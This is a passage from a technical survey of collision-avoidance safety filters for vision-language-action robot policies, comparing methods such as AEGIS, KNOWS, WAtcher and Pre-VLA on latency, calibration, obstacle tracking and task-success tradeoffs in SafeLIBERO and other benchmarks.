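These filters learn one fixed definition of failure. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user can change the definition at run time by supplying an image of what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026) uses text instead, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It also reports that adding this text to the VLA model's own instruction, a simpler approach, can have little effect on the model's actions.

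Their filter has no world model. It reuses the internal features of π0.5 as its state and works as follows:

1. The vision-language part of π0.5 processes two camera images, the constraint and the robot's own state. The filter averages the resulting 968 tokens into one list $z$ of 2,048 numbers.
2. A learned critic computes $Q(z, a_{\text{nom}})$ for the nominal action. If the score is at least $\epsilon$, the robot executes that action.
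3. Otherwise the filter generates 100 noisy copies of the nominal action. In the block-stacking task it adds 100 actions from a safety policy trained together with the critic.
4. The robot executes the candidate closest to the nominal action among those that score above $\epsilon$.
5. If no candidate does, it executes the safety policy's average action.

Steps 3 and 4 approximate the solution of

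$$\min_a \|a - a_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(z,a) > \epsilon,$$

which is the barrier program with a learned critic in place of the distance constraint. The sampling takes about 220 ms, so the simulator had to wait for the filter. Executing the safety policy directly takes 43 ms.

In Safe Grab, the robot carries a block to a goal while avoiding the named objects. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of constraint. In Stack Blocks, the constraint names the next block to grasp. The filtered controllers were simple scripts that ignored the constraint, not VLA models. The researchers compared the filter with a set of separate filters, one per constraint, and with a version that received exact object positions and a coded constraint. Each condition used 50 scenes:

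| Filter | Safe Grab: success / collisions | Safe Wipe: dirt removed / collisions | Three blocks: full stack / correct order | Four blocks: full stack / correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 76% | 62% / 84% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| One per constraint, images | 54% / 56% | 6% / 58% | 34% / 74% | 2% / 50% |
| One for all constraints, images and text | 40% / 46% | 6% / 72% | 52% / 80% | 0% / 64% |
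| One for all constraints, exact positions | 60% / 46% | 9% / 48% | 48% / 82% | 14% / 94% |

The filter responds to the text. In a separate Safe Grab test, the arm hit the named obstacle in 26% of runs and touched an unnamed object in 74%. With objects the filter hadn't seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so naming an object made little difference.

Its protection is weak, though. Nearly half of the Safe Grab episodes still ended in a collision, and using exact positions didn't lower that number, so perception can't be the only problem. The arm also tended to jitter in front of obstacles without making progress, much like the standstill that barrier filters produce.

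These experiments also do not test harms that no formula can define, because the critic learned from distances measured in the simulator. The researchers had considered using a vision-language model to label failures from images, but the best of the eleven they tried, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of them.

### An exact simulator as the world model

With an exact simulator as its world model, Bolla's filter from the previous section made every combination of policy and benchmark safer:

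| Policy | Benchmark | Episodes | Gain in safe episodes (points) | Episodes made safe / made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 | 46 / 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 | 50 / 3 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 | 64 / 1 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 | 122 / 7 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 | 74 / 0 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 15.7 | 33 / 0 |
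| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 25.7 | 55 / 1 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, three tasks | 107 | 30.8 | 33 / 0 |

LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to the LIBERO scenes, and RoboCasa simulates household tasks. One task with a coffee mug accounts for 24 of the 33 RoboCasa episodes that the filter made safe. π0.5 rarely completed that task with or without the filter.

As mentioned above, task success for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. In the other cases, it changed by no more than three percentage points. Safe success on LIBERO-10 rose from 62.0% to 81.5% because many of the unfiltered successes had involved a violation.

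Bolla also examined 171 decisions at which none of 64 chunks was safe. Drawing another 64 chunks produced a safe one in 6.4% of cases, while making small edits to the first chunk produced one in 76.6%. A safe motion therefore usually existed close to the nominal one, though the policy hadn't generated it. This favours correcting chunks over drawing new ones. In full episodes, however, the edits were no better than the filter's two fallback motions.

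### Recognising danger and ranking actions

A real robot has no exact simulator, so Bolla also trained six critics to predict whether a chunk would violate a constraint. The training data contained simulator labels for 16 chunks at each of 46,202 decisions.

A common test of such a critic is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe chunk a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Pooled over all decisions, the five critics that received the chunk as input scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The sixth received only the current state and also scored 0.864.

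Suppose, for example, that 12 of the 16 candidate chunks at each decision are unsafe when the gripper is in a crowded spot, but only 1 is when it is in open space. If both situations are equally common, a critic that detects only crowding reaches an AUROC of 0.86. But it gives all 16 chunks at a decision the same score, so it can't help the filter choose between them.

Bolla measured ranking on 289 contested decisions, where some of the 16 chunks were safe and others weren't, and compared only chunks from the same decision. The five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. In 104 of these decisions, the policy's first chunk was unsafe. The best critic picked a safe chunk in 56% of those cases, compared with 39% for a random choice.

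Models that explicitly predict the future ranked no better. A learned dynamics model reached 0.571 and a latent world model about 0.45. Cosmos Policy, which generates video of the expected outcome, predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm from assuming that nothing moved.

These results may reflect the training data more than learned critics in general. Only 1,641 of the training decisions (3.6%) were contested, and all came from one policy. Bolla retrained the critics with different amounts of contested data and found that more of it slightly improved the ranking.

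Another option is to keep the simulator and give it estimated object positions. Bolla tested this by adding random errors to the positions. At a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognised unsafe first chunks well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but it picked a safe replacement in only 61% of cases, down from 100% without the errors. In full episodes, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss arose because some objects appeared to have already moved more than the permitted 5 mm, which stopped the filter from flagging new violations. Without that effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

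Median error was also a poor guide to the safety gain. An image-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 mm on objects the robot should leave alone gave a gain 6.5 points smaller than random errors with about the same median did. One in ten of its errors on those objects exceeded 3.4 mm, and it was less accurate on the objects the robot was handling.

Ellipsoid filters tolerate errors of centimetres, as Agarwal's tests showed, because the ellipsoids fit loosely and keep the robot well away from the obstacle. Bolla's filter, by contrast, may have to distinguish an action chunk that pushes a bowl 4 mm from one that pushes it 6 mm.

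### Detecting a hazard and retreating

A filter can back the arm away from danger without ranking the policy's chunks. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a world-action model, a policy that generates both commands and a short video of their expected result. The video part predicts the outcome of each chunk in two denoising steps, and a small network called Safe-Guard scores the risk in 32 ms. If the risk is too high, the arm moves back towards where the last accepted chunk began. In simulation, three rejections in a row stop the robot.

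Shan and colleagues trained Safe-Guard on 25,434 labelled examples. They made most of these by altering demonstrations, executing the altered versions and recording contacts and drops. On training-set tasks in new scenes, Safe-Guard reduced the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. After further training on 258 examples checked by people, it reduced staged hazards on a real arm from 43 out of 60 to 6 out of 60.

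Safe-Guard also scored 94.2% on a 300-question test that includes 101 pairs of chunks starting from the same state. If each pair contains one safe and one hazardous chunk, a network given only the scene would get one question in each pair wrong and score at most 66%. Learned models can therefore tell chunks apart at a single state, at least when the hazards are deliberate. Sixteen chunks drawn from one policy probably differ less than a safe chunk and a deliberately hazardous one.

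### Pre-VLA screens for task quality

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also checks each chunk before the robot executes it. A large pretrained network processes the instruction, images, robot state and chunk, and a small added network outputs the probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is below 0.275, the policy draws another chunk, up to a limit of five. If none passes, the robot executes the one with the best predicted effect on the task, so this filter never stops the robot.

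The training labels come from a critic that estimates future task reward. Its estimate $V_\psi$ is unrelated to the reachability value above. The label for a chunk of $K$ commands depends mainly on its advantage,

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^K V_\psi(x_{t+K}) - V_\psi(x_t),$$

which is the reward $r$ collected during the chunk plus the change in expected reward. After a serious failure such as a collision or a dropped object, the middle term becomes zero, and chunks shortly before a failure get a penalty. Physical harm therefore affects the label, but mostly as a cause of task failure. A chunk that nudges a mug and still brings the gripper to the bowl could count as valid.

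The experiments likewise measure task success, not collisions. With the policy RynnVLA-002 and 10,000 episodes per suite, the success rates were:

| LIBERO suite | Policy alone | With Pre-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 10.29% | 19.61% |
| Goal | 72.25% | 81.26% |
| Object | 1.14% | 3.95% |
| Spatial | 39.48% | 45.66% |
| Average | 30.79% | 37.62% |

Choosing at random among several chunks did not consistently improve results, so the gain comes from the verifier's choices, not just from extra draws. The unfiltered policy was weak, which left plenty of room for improvement, but success also rose from 86.51% to 90.72% on six tasks it already did well.

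Each check takes 183.9 ms on average. With the checks and extra draws, a decision takes about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.6. A chunk of five commands lasts a quarter of a second at 20 Hz, so the robot would spend most of its time waiting. Sun and colleagues still consider 1.1 seconds fast enough for most tasks.

### What calibration adds

The proof behind a barrier filter relies on known shapes and a known model of the robot's motion, which a learned value function doesn't have. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved value function could be trusted only as far as the training data behind its two learned parts, the world model and the failure classifier.

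Conformal calibration bounds the probability that a filter lets an unsafe action through. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to any critic that gives risky actions high scores. The critic scores $n$ unsafe actions it hasn't seen, and the $k$-th lowest score becomes the threshold, where $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the $n$ others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most $\delta$. With 598 unsafe actions and $\delta = 2\%$, the threshold is the 11th lowest score.

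The bound holds even with a poor critic, but the filter then rejects more safe actions. The bound applies to one action at a time. If a policy proposes 35 unsafe actions in an episode and the filter misses each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is 51%. The bound is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so the filter can miss one kind much more often.

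This happened in the experiment by Mootz and colleagues, in which a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a movable block. The block was visible in the images, but the world model had learned to predict the ball's motion, and its latent state held almost no information about the block. A filter based on that state accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those made hazardous by the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions, and the planner reached the goal in only 39% of episodes. With a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions. The planner then reached the goal in 72% of episodes, as often as without a filter.

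The calibration data came from random actions, and the paper leaves extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work. A VLA policy would raise the same problem, since its mistakes are not random either.

### Errors outside the training data

When a geometric filter has the wrong position for a bottle, the error is a distance, and an engineer can add a margin for it. A world model's errors can't be measured this way, and they can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car driving into an obstacle, which never happened in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

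Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration. Because they have only familiar data to calibrate on, the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar situations the filter will miss.

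The networks' predictions can also agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Their filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and scores the action by the lowest value of $V$ within that radius.

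They tested the method on recorded motions of a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as this method did. The method takes about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the alternatives. Cao and Bansal point out that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first wrong prediction leads to a failure.

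## Running fast enough, with up-to-date obstacle positions

Many of the learned filters above take longer than one control step to check a command. A barrier filter's own calculation is short, and most of the time goes to the policy and to locating the obstacles. At 20 Hz, all the work that each command requires has to fit into 50 ms:

| Filter | Correcting or checking a command | Locating obstacles while the robot moves |
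|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.356 ms | none (it locates the obstacle once, at the start) |
| PACS | 0.20 ms per check, plus about 5 ms per chunk | relies on outside measurements, not included |
| Multi-link shield | 2.0 ms (2.2 ms at the 99th percentile) | 3.1 ms at every fifth step |
| KNOWS | 11.4 ms | 37.8 ms |

Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS on a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The policy took about 47 times as long as the correction, or roughly 17 ms per command, which is presumably the time for one call averaged over the commands in its chunk. PACS takes 5 ms to compute a new timed path, which it does once per 0.2 seconds of motion. The barrier filter that Römer and colleagues used for comparison took 0.64 ms. Agarwal timed his shield on a laptop CPU, so a barrier program doesn't need a graphics card.

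The barrier program in KNOWS is slower than the others, probably because of the surrounding software. It has one constraint per obstacle, but Agarwal's program has five constraints and takes only 2 ms with the same solver. Even in KNOWS, perception takes three quarters of the filter's time.

The calculation does become the bottleneck in some methods covered earlier, such as Jun and Joa's program for a mixture of plans (80 ms) and the safeguard that queries a collision checker (1.27 seconds per chunk).

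### How KNOWS identifies the target

AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to name the obstacle, and this step is too slow to repeat while the robot moves. On Agarwal's laptop, naming takes 1.15 seconds and detecting the obstacle in two camera views takes another 0.46 seconds. KNOWS skips the naming and reads the current target from the policy itself.

The layers of a model like π0.5 contain attention heads, which compute how strongly each token draws on the others. For action tokens, these values form a coarse map of the parts of the image that influence the motion. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads during four episodes and measured how much attention fell on the object to be grasped and, after the grasp, on its destination. Only a few heads scored highly. The researchers used the best one, head 3 in layer 12, in all their main experiments.

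KNOWS then identifies the target as follows:

1. It stores the chosen layer's inputs during the policy call and recomputes the attention of that one head afterwards. This takes 0.8 ms. Fast attention software never stores the full map, and switching to slower software that does would cost too much time.
2. It projects each object's ellipsoid onto the camera image and adds up the attention inside the outline.
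3. It sums this over recent frames and divides by the area that the object covers.
4. If the top object leads the next one by a set gap, it becomes the target and is exempt from the constraints. Otherwise every object counts as an obstacle.

Suppose a box covers 40 image patches and receives 40% of the attention, while a bowl covers 10 patches and receives 30%. The bowl gets 3% per patch and the box 1%, so the bowl is the target.

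Turning the attention map into a target object takes 9.4 ms. Park and colleagues call reading the target effectively free, but that applies only to the earlier step of obtaining the map. Each policy call produces eight commands, so a new map arrives only every 400 ms, although they describe the target as updated at every control step.

A segmentation network, YOLOE, outlines the movable objects in each new image (19.3 ms), and depth measurements give their centres (9.1 ms). The ellipsoids keep the shape and size fitted at the start of the episode, so only their positions change. When the arm hides an object, its ellipsoid stays at the last known position. When two objects swap labels, the tracker corrects the swap by comparing their colours.

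### Whether KNOWS reaches 20 Hz

The complete wrapper takes 49.3 ms per command, and the policy call adds roughly 30 ms per command. If the two run one after the other, each command takes about 80 ms, and the robot runs at 12.5 Hz. It reaches 20 Hz only if they run in parallel, with the policy computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

Park and colleagues made this possible by running the policy on one workstation graphics card and the filter on another. On a shared card, the two would slow each other down.

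Even with the wrapper running in parallel, the mean time over 200 steps is 49.3 ms, only 0.7 ms under the limit. If the standard deviation were just 2 ms, more than a third of the steps would miss the limit. A lighter segmentation network or a lower image resolution would help, as Park and colleagues suggest.

### Results with stationary and moving obstacles

The main comparison is with a filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it. Averaged over the four SafeLIBERO suites, with 800 episodes per entry, the rates of collision and safe success were:

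| Obstacle | No filter | Fixed position | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, near the target (Level I) | 87.6% / 11.5% | 17.8% / 63.1% | 23.6% / 59.9% |
| Stationary, in the path (Level II) | 77.0% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 55.6% | 31.3% / 53.8% |
| Moving (Level III) | 76.3% / 21.4% | 70.8% / 25.5% | 26.9% / 55.8% |

At Level III, the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. This leaves the fixed ellipsoid in the wrong place, and the fixed filter is hardly better than no filter. KNOWS has a collision rate 44 percentage points lower than the fixed filter's. The abstract gives this reduction as 43%, but the relative reduction is 62%.

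When obstacles stayed still, KNOWS's collision rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the fixed filter's. The fixed filter gets exact information from the simulator, while KNOWS can misplace an object or misidentify the target. The gap was largest in the Long suite at Level II, where KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes and the fixed filter in 14.0%. The target changes partway through these tasks, which may make it harder to identify.

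### When the filter depends on the policy it checks

Suppose the instruction mentions a bowl, but the policy mistakes a mug for it. The policy's attention then falls on the mug, so KNOWS exempts the mug and no constraint keeps the arm away from it. AEGIS can also pick the wrong obstacle, but it uses a separate model, whose errors are less likely to coincide with the policy's.

Park and colleagues' own data suggest that the problem is real. They recorded the attention, without using it for control, in 80 episodes from the Long suite, 44 of which succeeded. Early attention on the correct target was weaker in the episodes that later failed, and it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89. Early attention on the destination was almost uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.55.

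The paper presents this as an advantage, because weak attention could serve as a warning and a better policy would also improve the filter. But the filter also gets its worst information when the policy is doing badly, which is when the robot most needs protection. Requiring a gap in attention between the top two objects keeps every object protected when attention is spread out, but it doesn't help when attention is firmly on the wrong object.

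A separate model can also fail. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the shield guarded the wrong object. An engineer could combine the two approaches by having a separate model list the objects the task allows the robot to touch. For "put the bowl on the plate", the list would contain the bowl and the plate. The attention would only determine which of them is the current target, so the mug would stay protected.

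### What an out-of-date position costs

Agarwal measured the effect of stale positions with an obstacle that moves 300 mm away from its starting point at 50 mm/s and then stops. His shield tracks it with optical flow, which follows small patches of the image from frame to frame:

1. At the start, the shield selects a grid of pixels on the obstacle, using depth to leave out the background.
2. At every fifth control step, it measures how far each pixel has moved and takes the median.
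3. It converts this shift into a new position for the ellipsoid's centre, assuming that the obstacle stays at the same height and doesn't turn much.
4. If the shift is implausibly large or the obstacle no longer looks the same, the ellipsoid stays where it is while the tracker searches nearby.

Each condition had 624 episodes:

| Information about the obstacle | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
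| Position frozen at the start | 30.29% |
| Repeated detection | 30.13% |
| Detected shape, optical flow | 22.44% |
| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

Optical flow recovers about two thirds of the protection lost by freezing the position. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the frozen and repeated-detection versions used the benchmark's original description of the obstacle, while the detector in the optical-flow version received a corrected one. A second experiment used the original description throughout and varied the interval between updates:

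| Control steps between updates | Obstacle's movement in that time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 | 2.5 to 50 mm | 22.76% to 24.84% |
| 40 | 100 mm | 28.37% |
| 80 | 200 mm | 29.97% |
| No updates | 300 mm in total | 30.29% |

Updating obstacle positions at every step was no better than updating them at every fifth. The tracker's position error was 48 to 50 mm regardless of the interval, so the obstacle's movement between updates added comparatively little for intervals of up to 20 steps. Even with the obstacle's true motion, collisions fell only to 21.47%.

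The safe interval between position updates depends on the obstacle's speed. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 50 mm in one control step, as far as Agarwal's obstacle moves in 20 steps. These results don't support updating a hand's position only every quarter of a second.

Obstacles that kept moving were also harder to avoid. The shield's collision rate was 22% to 25% for obstacles that moved away once and stopped, but 34% for one that circled and 37% for one that went back and forth.

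### Why repeated detection did not help

Agarwal's system reran the object detector during the episode to keep the obstacle's position current, but the collision rate hardly changed. The system accepted a new detection only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted position, to avoid jumping to another object. The obstacle moves 50 mm in one second, so if the system misses it for that long, it starts rejecting correct detections while the obstacle moves even further from the last accepted position. The system accepted at least one update in only 184 of the 624 episodes.

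Each detection also produced a slightly different ellipsoid. When the obstacle was stationary and the first estimate would have stayed valid, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.81 points.

The third problem is that detection is slow. One detection takes 458 ms, about 148 times as long as an optical-flow update, and runs on the same graphics processor as the policy. By the time it finishes, the obstacle has moved another 23 mm.

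These problems come more from this implementation than from running a neural network repeatedly. KNOWS runs a network at every step and handles moving obstacles well. Like the optical-flow tracker, it keeps the original shape and updates only the position, and it uses a much faster network on a much faster computer.

Both systems fit their ellipsoids at the start of the episode. If a person reaches in later, the hand has no ellipsoid, however often the systems update the others.

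### The policy call on a robot's own computer

A robot that carries its own computer can't rely on two workstation graphics cards. A π0.5 call originally took 343 ms on the integrated graphics processor in Agarwal's laptop. He cut this to 177.3 ms by removing an empty third camera slot, shortening the padding after the instruction and using five denoising steps instead of ten. The shortened call took 446 ms on the laptop's neural processor and 7.8 seconds on its CPU.

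The shorter call made the results slightly worse. With stationary obstacles, the shield's collision rate rose by 1.75 points. With the obstacle that moved 300 mm away, collisions barely changed, but safe success fell by 3.53 points.

Specialised software can shorten the call much further. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two small computers suitable for robots. On one of them, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a π0.5 call fell from 318 ms to 44 ms after the researchers compiled the model, merged many small GPU operations and stored the weights in 4 bits. Earlier, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) used VLA-Perf to estimate a similar theoretical time of 53 ms per call, or 19 calls per second, for the older π0 on the same computer.

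The 4-bit weights change the policy's actions. The cosine similarity between the new and original actions stayed at 0.93 or higher, which allows an angle of up to about 22° between the two action vectors. An engineer would have to measure collisions and task success again with the 4-bit weights.

At 44 ms, the policy could run at almost every control step and still leave time for the multi-link shield. Perception like that in KNOWS would then be the slowest component. Xu and colleagues found a similar shift within another model, GR00T N1.7. As the rest of the model call got faster, the share of its time spent preparing images and text on the CPU rose from 12% to 39%.

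The benchmark tests whether a model keeps up with the robot by dividing the time for one call by the number of commands it returns. Ten of the 19 model configurations passed on the Jetson at 20 Hz. But a model with slow calls can pass if each call returns a long chunk of commands. The standard π0.5 configuration executes 50 commands per call, so the last one depends on images about 2.5 seconds old. A filter with its own tracker can still react during that time, but the policy can't plan a new route.

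### Average load and the pause between chunks

The average load of Agarwal's system is the policy call spread over ten commands, plus one barrier correction, plus a fifth of an optical-flow update:

$$\frac{177.3}{10} + 2.0 + \frac{3.1}{5} \approx 20.3 \text{ ms per 50 ms step}.$$

This is only 41% of the available time. The shield accounts for 2.6 ms and uses about 0.45 J per chunk, compared with 7.86 J for the policy call.

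If the robot requests a new chunk only after executing the old one, it pauses for 177.3 ms before the next command, which the average does not show. Ten commands then take 677 ms instead of 500 ms, so the robot executes about 15 commands per second instead of 20.

The arm's behavior during the pause depends on the low-level controller. If the controller treats commands as displacements, the arm soon stops but can't back away from an approaching object. If the controller holds the last velocity, the arm keeps moving without a new safety check. Real-time chunking removes the pause but can conflict with the filter's corrections, as described earlier.

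Agarwal also ran the system on a real SO-101 arm with the same laptop, including tests with an obstacle that someone carried. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and in 11 of 16 without it.

### Why the worst case matters more than the mean

A robot that reacts in 20 ms on average can still hit a hand during a step that takes 200 ms, so safety standards for machinery use the slowest response. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies ISO 13855, which multiplies the total stopping time by a fixed approach speed (1.6 m/s for a walking person, 2 m/s for a reaching hand) and adds an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor undetected. According to drivesandcontrols.ca's *safety standard en iso 13855*, the 2024 edition uses the highest of ten measured response times.

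The choice makes a large difference with Agarwal's figures. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 4 cm in 20.3 ms, the average load per step. If it starts moving at the start of a pause between chunks, it covers 35 cm before the filter runs again.

One step in a hundred takes longer than the 99th percentile, which at 20 Hz means one every five seconds on average. This is a serious problem for a wrapper that averages 49.3 ms, because each step lasts only 50 ms. A 2.2 ms barrier program could take 20 times as long and still finish in time.

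The policy's computation time can also vary. Flow matching runs a fixed number of denoising steps, but some token-by-token models produce more tokens for some scenes than others. Xu and colleagues tested four such configurations on 24 images from a single episode and found that the time per call varied by 12% to 122%.

Simulated collision rates can miss these problems altogether, because a simulator normally stands still until the next command arrives.

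### What a margin for delay has to include

A filter that allows for delay needs an upper bound on each of the following:

- the age of the obstacle's position, including camera delay, processing and the wait for the next update
- the time needed to compute a command and the time for which the robot holds it
- any pause in which the filter doesn't run
- the time and distance the arm needs to stop
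- the errors in the measured positions of the obstacle and the arm

In Agarwal's system, the last command before an update ends when the obstacle's position is 250 ms old. Tracking and correction together add about 6 ms, and a pause between chunks adds 177 ms, for a total of 433 ms. His obstacle moves 22 mm in that time, and the margin in the loose ellipsoids can partly cover this movement. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s would move 69 cm. Neither distance accounts for camera delay or braking.

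Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, show how to include delay in a barrier constraint. If an obstacle approaches at speed $v_{\text{ob}}$, the clearance shrinks even while the gripper stands still. The limit on the gripper's own approach speed $v$ therefore becomes

$$v \le \alpha h - v_{\text{ob}}.$$

With a delay, the filter has to use the values predicted for the moment when the command takes effect, and then subtract bounds $\varepsilon_h$ and $\varepsilon_v$ on the prediction errors:

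$$v \le \alpha(\hat h - \varepsilon_h) - (\hat v_{\text{ob}} + \varepsilon_v).$$

Suppose the measured clearance is 20 mm, the gripper approaches at 0.1 m/s, the obstacle approaches at 0.05 m/s and the delay is 0.1 seconds. With $\alpha = 10$, a filter that ignores both delay and obstacle motion allows 0.2 m/s, the gripper's full speed. But by the time the command takes effect, the gripper has moved 10 mm and the obstacle 5 mm, leaving a clearance of 5 mm. The limit is then $10 \times 0.005 - 0.05 = 0$, so the gripper has to stop.

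That still assumes the obstacle keeps a constant speed. If it can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², the error bounds are 12.5 mm for position and 0.25 m/s for speed, and the gripper would have to retreat at 0.375 m/s, nearly twice its maximum speed. The filter therefore has to begin slowing the gripper much further from the obstacle.

Molnar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car following another car with a one-second delay. A filter that ignored the delay failed even when the car ahead drove at constant speed. One that predicted the motion worked until the car ahead braked, and the version with error bounds remained safe throughout. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers the case where there is a known delay and the robot holds each command until the next update. Agarwal's barrier program has no term for obstacle velocity or for movement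 between updates, and he says that adding these would strengthen its guarantee.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds such a margin into a barrier filter for an industrial arm. Its $h$ is the smallest distance predicted between the arm and a person while the arm reacts for 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², minus 25 cm. When the arm moves at 0.2 m/s towards a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s, keeping $h$ from going negative requires a separation of about 66 cm. If the filter's optimization problem has no solution, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

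Margins of this size can make a robot very slow. In a 15,000-second simulation, an arm completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place route under a conventional rule that only slows it along its path. With one version of the barrier filter, the arm completed 994 rounds, but it did so by straying far from the path, which could take a VLA policy into out-of-distribution states.

The bounds can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors affect reaction time and braking. In its example, an extra 60 ms of reaction time adds 16 cm to the required distance, and weaker brakes add 70 cm.

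## How much task success filtering costs

A filter affects task success in two opposite ways. It prevents some failures by stopping collisions that could make the task impossible, such as knocking over a carton that then blocks the bowl behind it. It also causes failures, by pushing the arm to a place from which the policy can't continue or by holding it still until time runs out. The success rate shows only the net effect. If it is 60% with and without a filter, the filter may have changed nothing, or it may have rescued many episodes and spoiled as many others.

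### Where the failures go

Agarwal's static tests show how much a steady success rate can hide. He ran the same 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes without a filter and with the multi-link shield, keeping the obstacle's ellipsoid fixed. Collisions fell from 83.44% to 25.19%, but task success barely moved, from 60.00% to 61.62%. His rates correspond to these numbers of episodes:

| Outcome | No filter | Multi-link shield |
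|---|---|---|
| Success without a collision | 241 | 846 |
| Success with a collision | 719 | 140 |
| Failure without a collision | 24 | 351 |
| Failure with a collision | 616 | 263 |

Failures with a collision fell by 353, while failures without one rose by 327, from 1.50% of episodes to 21.94%, so there were 26 more successes.

The filter didn't cause all 327 failures. Some of these episodes would have failed anyway, with a collision, and failing without one is an improvement. The task success lost to filtering is the number of episodes in which the policy would have succeeded alone but failed under the filter. The totals don't determine this number, but it would be easy to count because both conditions used the same episodes and random seed.

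The filter's effect on task success also depends on whether an episode with a collision can count as a success. If knocking over the wine bottle makes the episode a failure, the filter raised success from 15% to 53%.

### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS raised π0.5's average success from 57.8% to 67.5% when the policy had full control of the gripper's motion. Collision avoidance rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Other groups have since run AEGIS on the same benchmark, among them Wilkinson and colleagues and Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, which presents a filter for the whole arm. In these three studies, task success without and with AEGIS was:

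| Suite | Hu and colleagues | Wilkinson and colleagues | Zhen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3% → 68.5% | 57.8% → 73.8% | 61.5% → 66.5% |
| Goal | 60.0% → 82.8% | 49.8% → 85.2% | 59.8% → 79.8% |
| Object | 57.5% → 72.5% | 49.5% → 68.2% | 60.5% → 69.0% |
| Long | 54.3% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 45.0% | 56.3% → 34.0% |
| Average | 57.8% → 67.5% | 49.1% → 68.1% | 59.5% → 62.3% |

(The last column adds safe and unsafe successes. Its unfiltered average is the mean of the four suites, slightly above the 58.6% in the paper's overall row.)

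All three groups found higher success with filtering in the three suites of short tasks, with the largest gain in Goal. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to preventing collisions that lead to task failure. The unfiltered policy can knock over an obstacle, which then hides the target. This happened most often in the Object suite when the obstacle was close by.

The effect of filtering on the Long suite is less clear. Success fell by 8 points in one study and 22 in another, and rose by 5.5 in the third. It also rose, from 35.8% to 43.8%, in Hu and colleagues' tests with a gripper that only translates. When the gripper could also rotate, AEGIS reached a similar success rate of 46.3%. Filtering looks helpful in the first setting and harmful in the second mainly because the unfiltered policy does much better when it can rotate the gripper.

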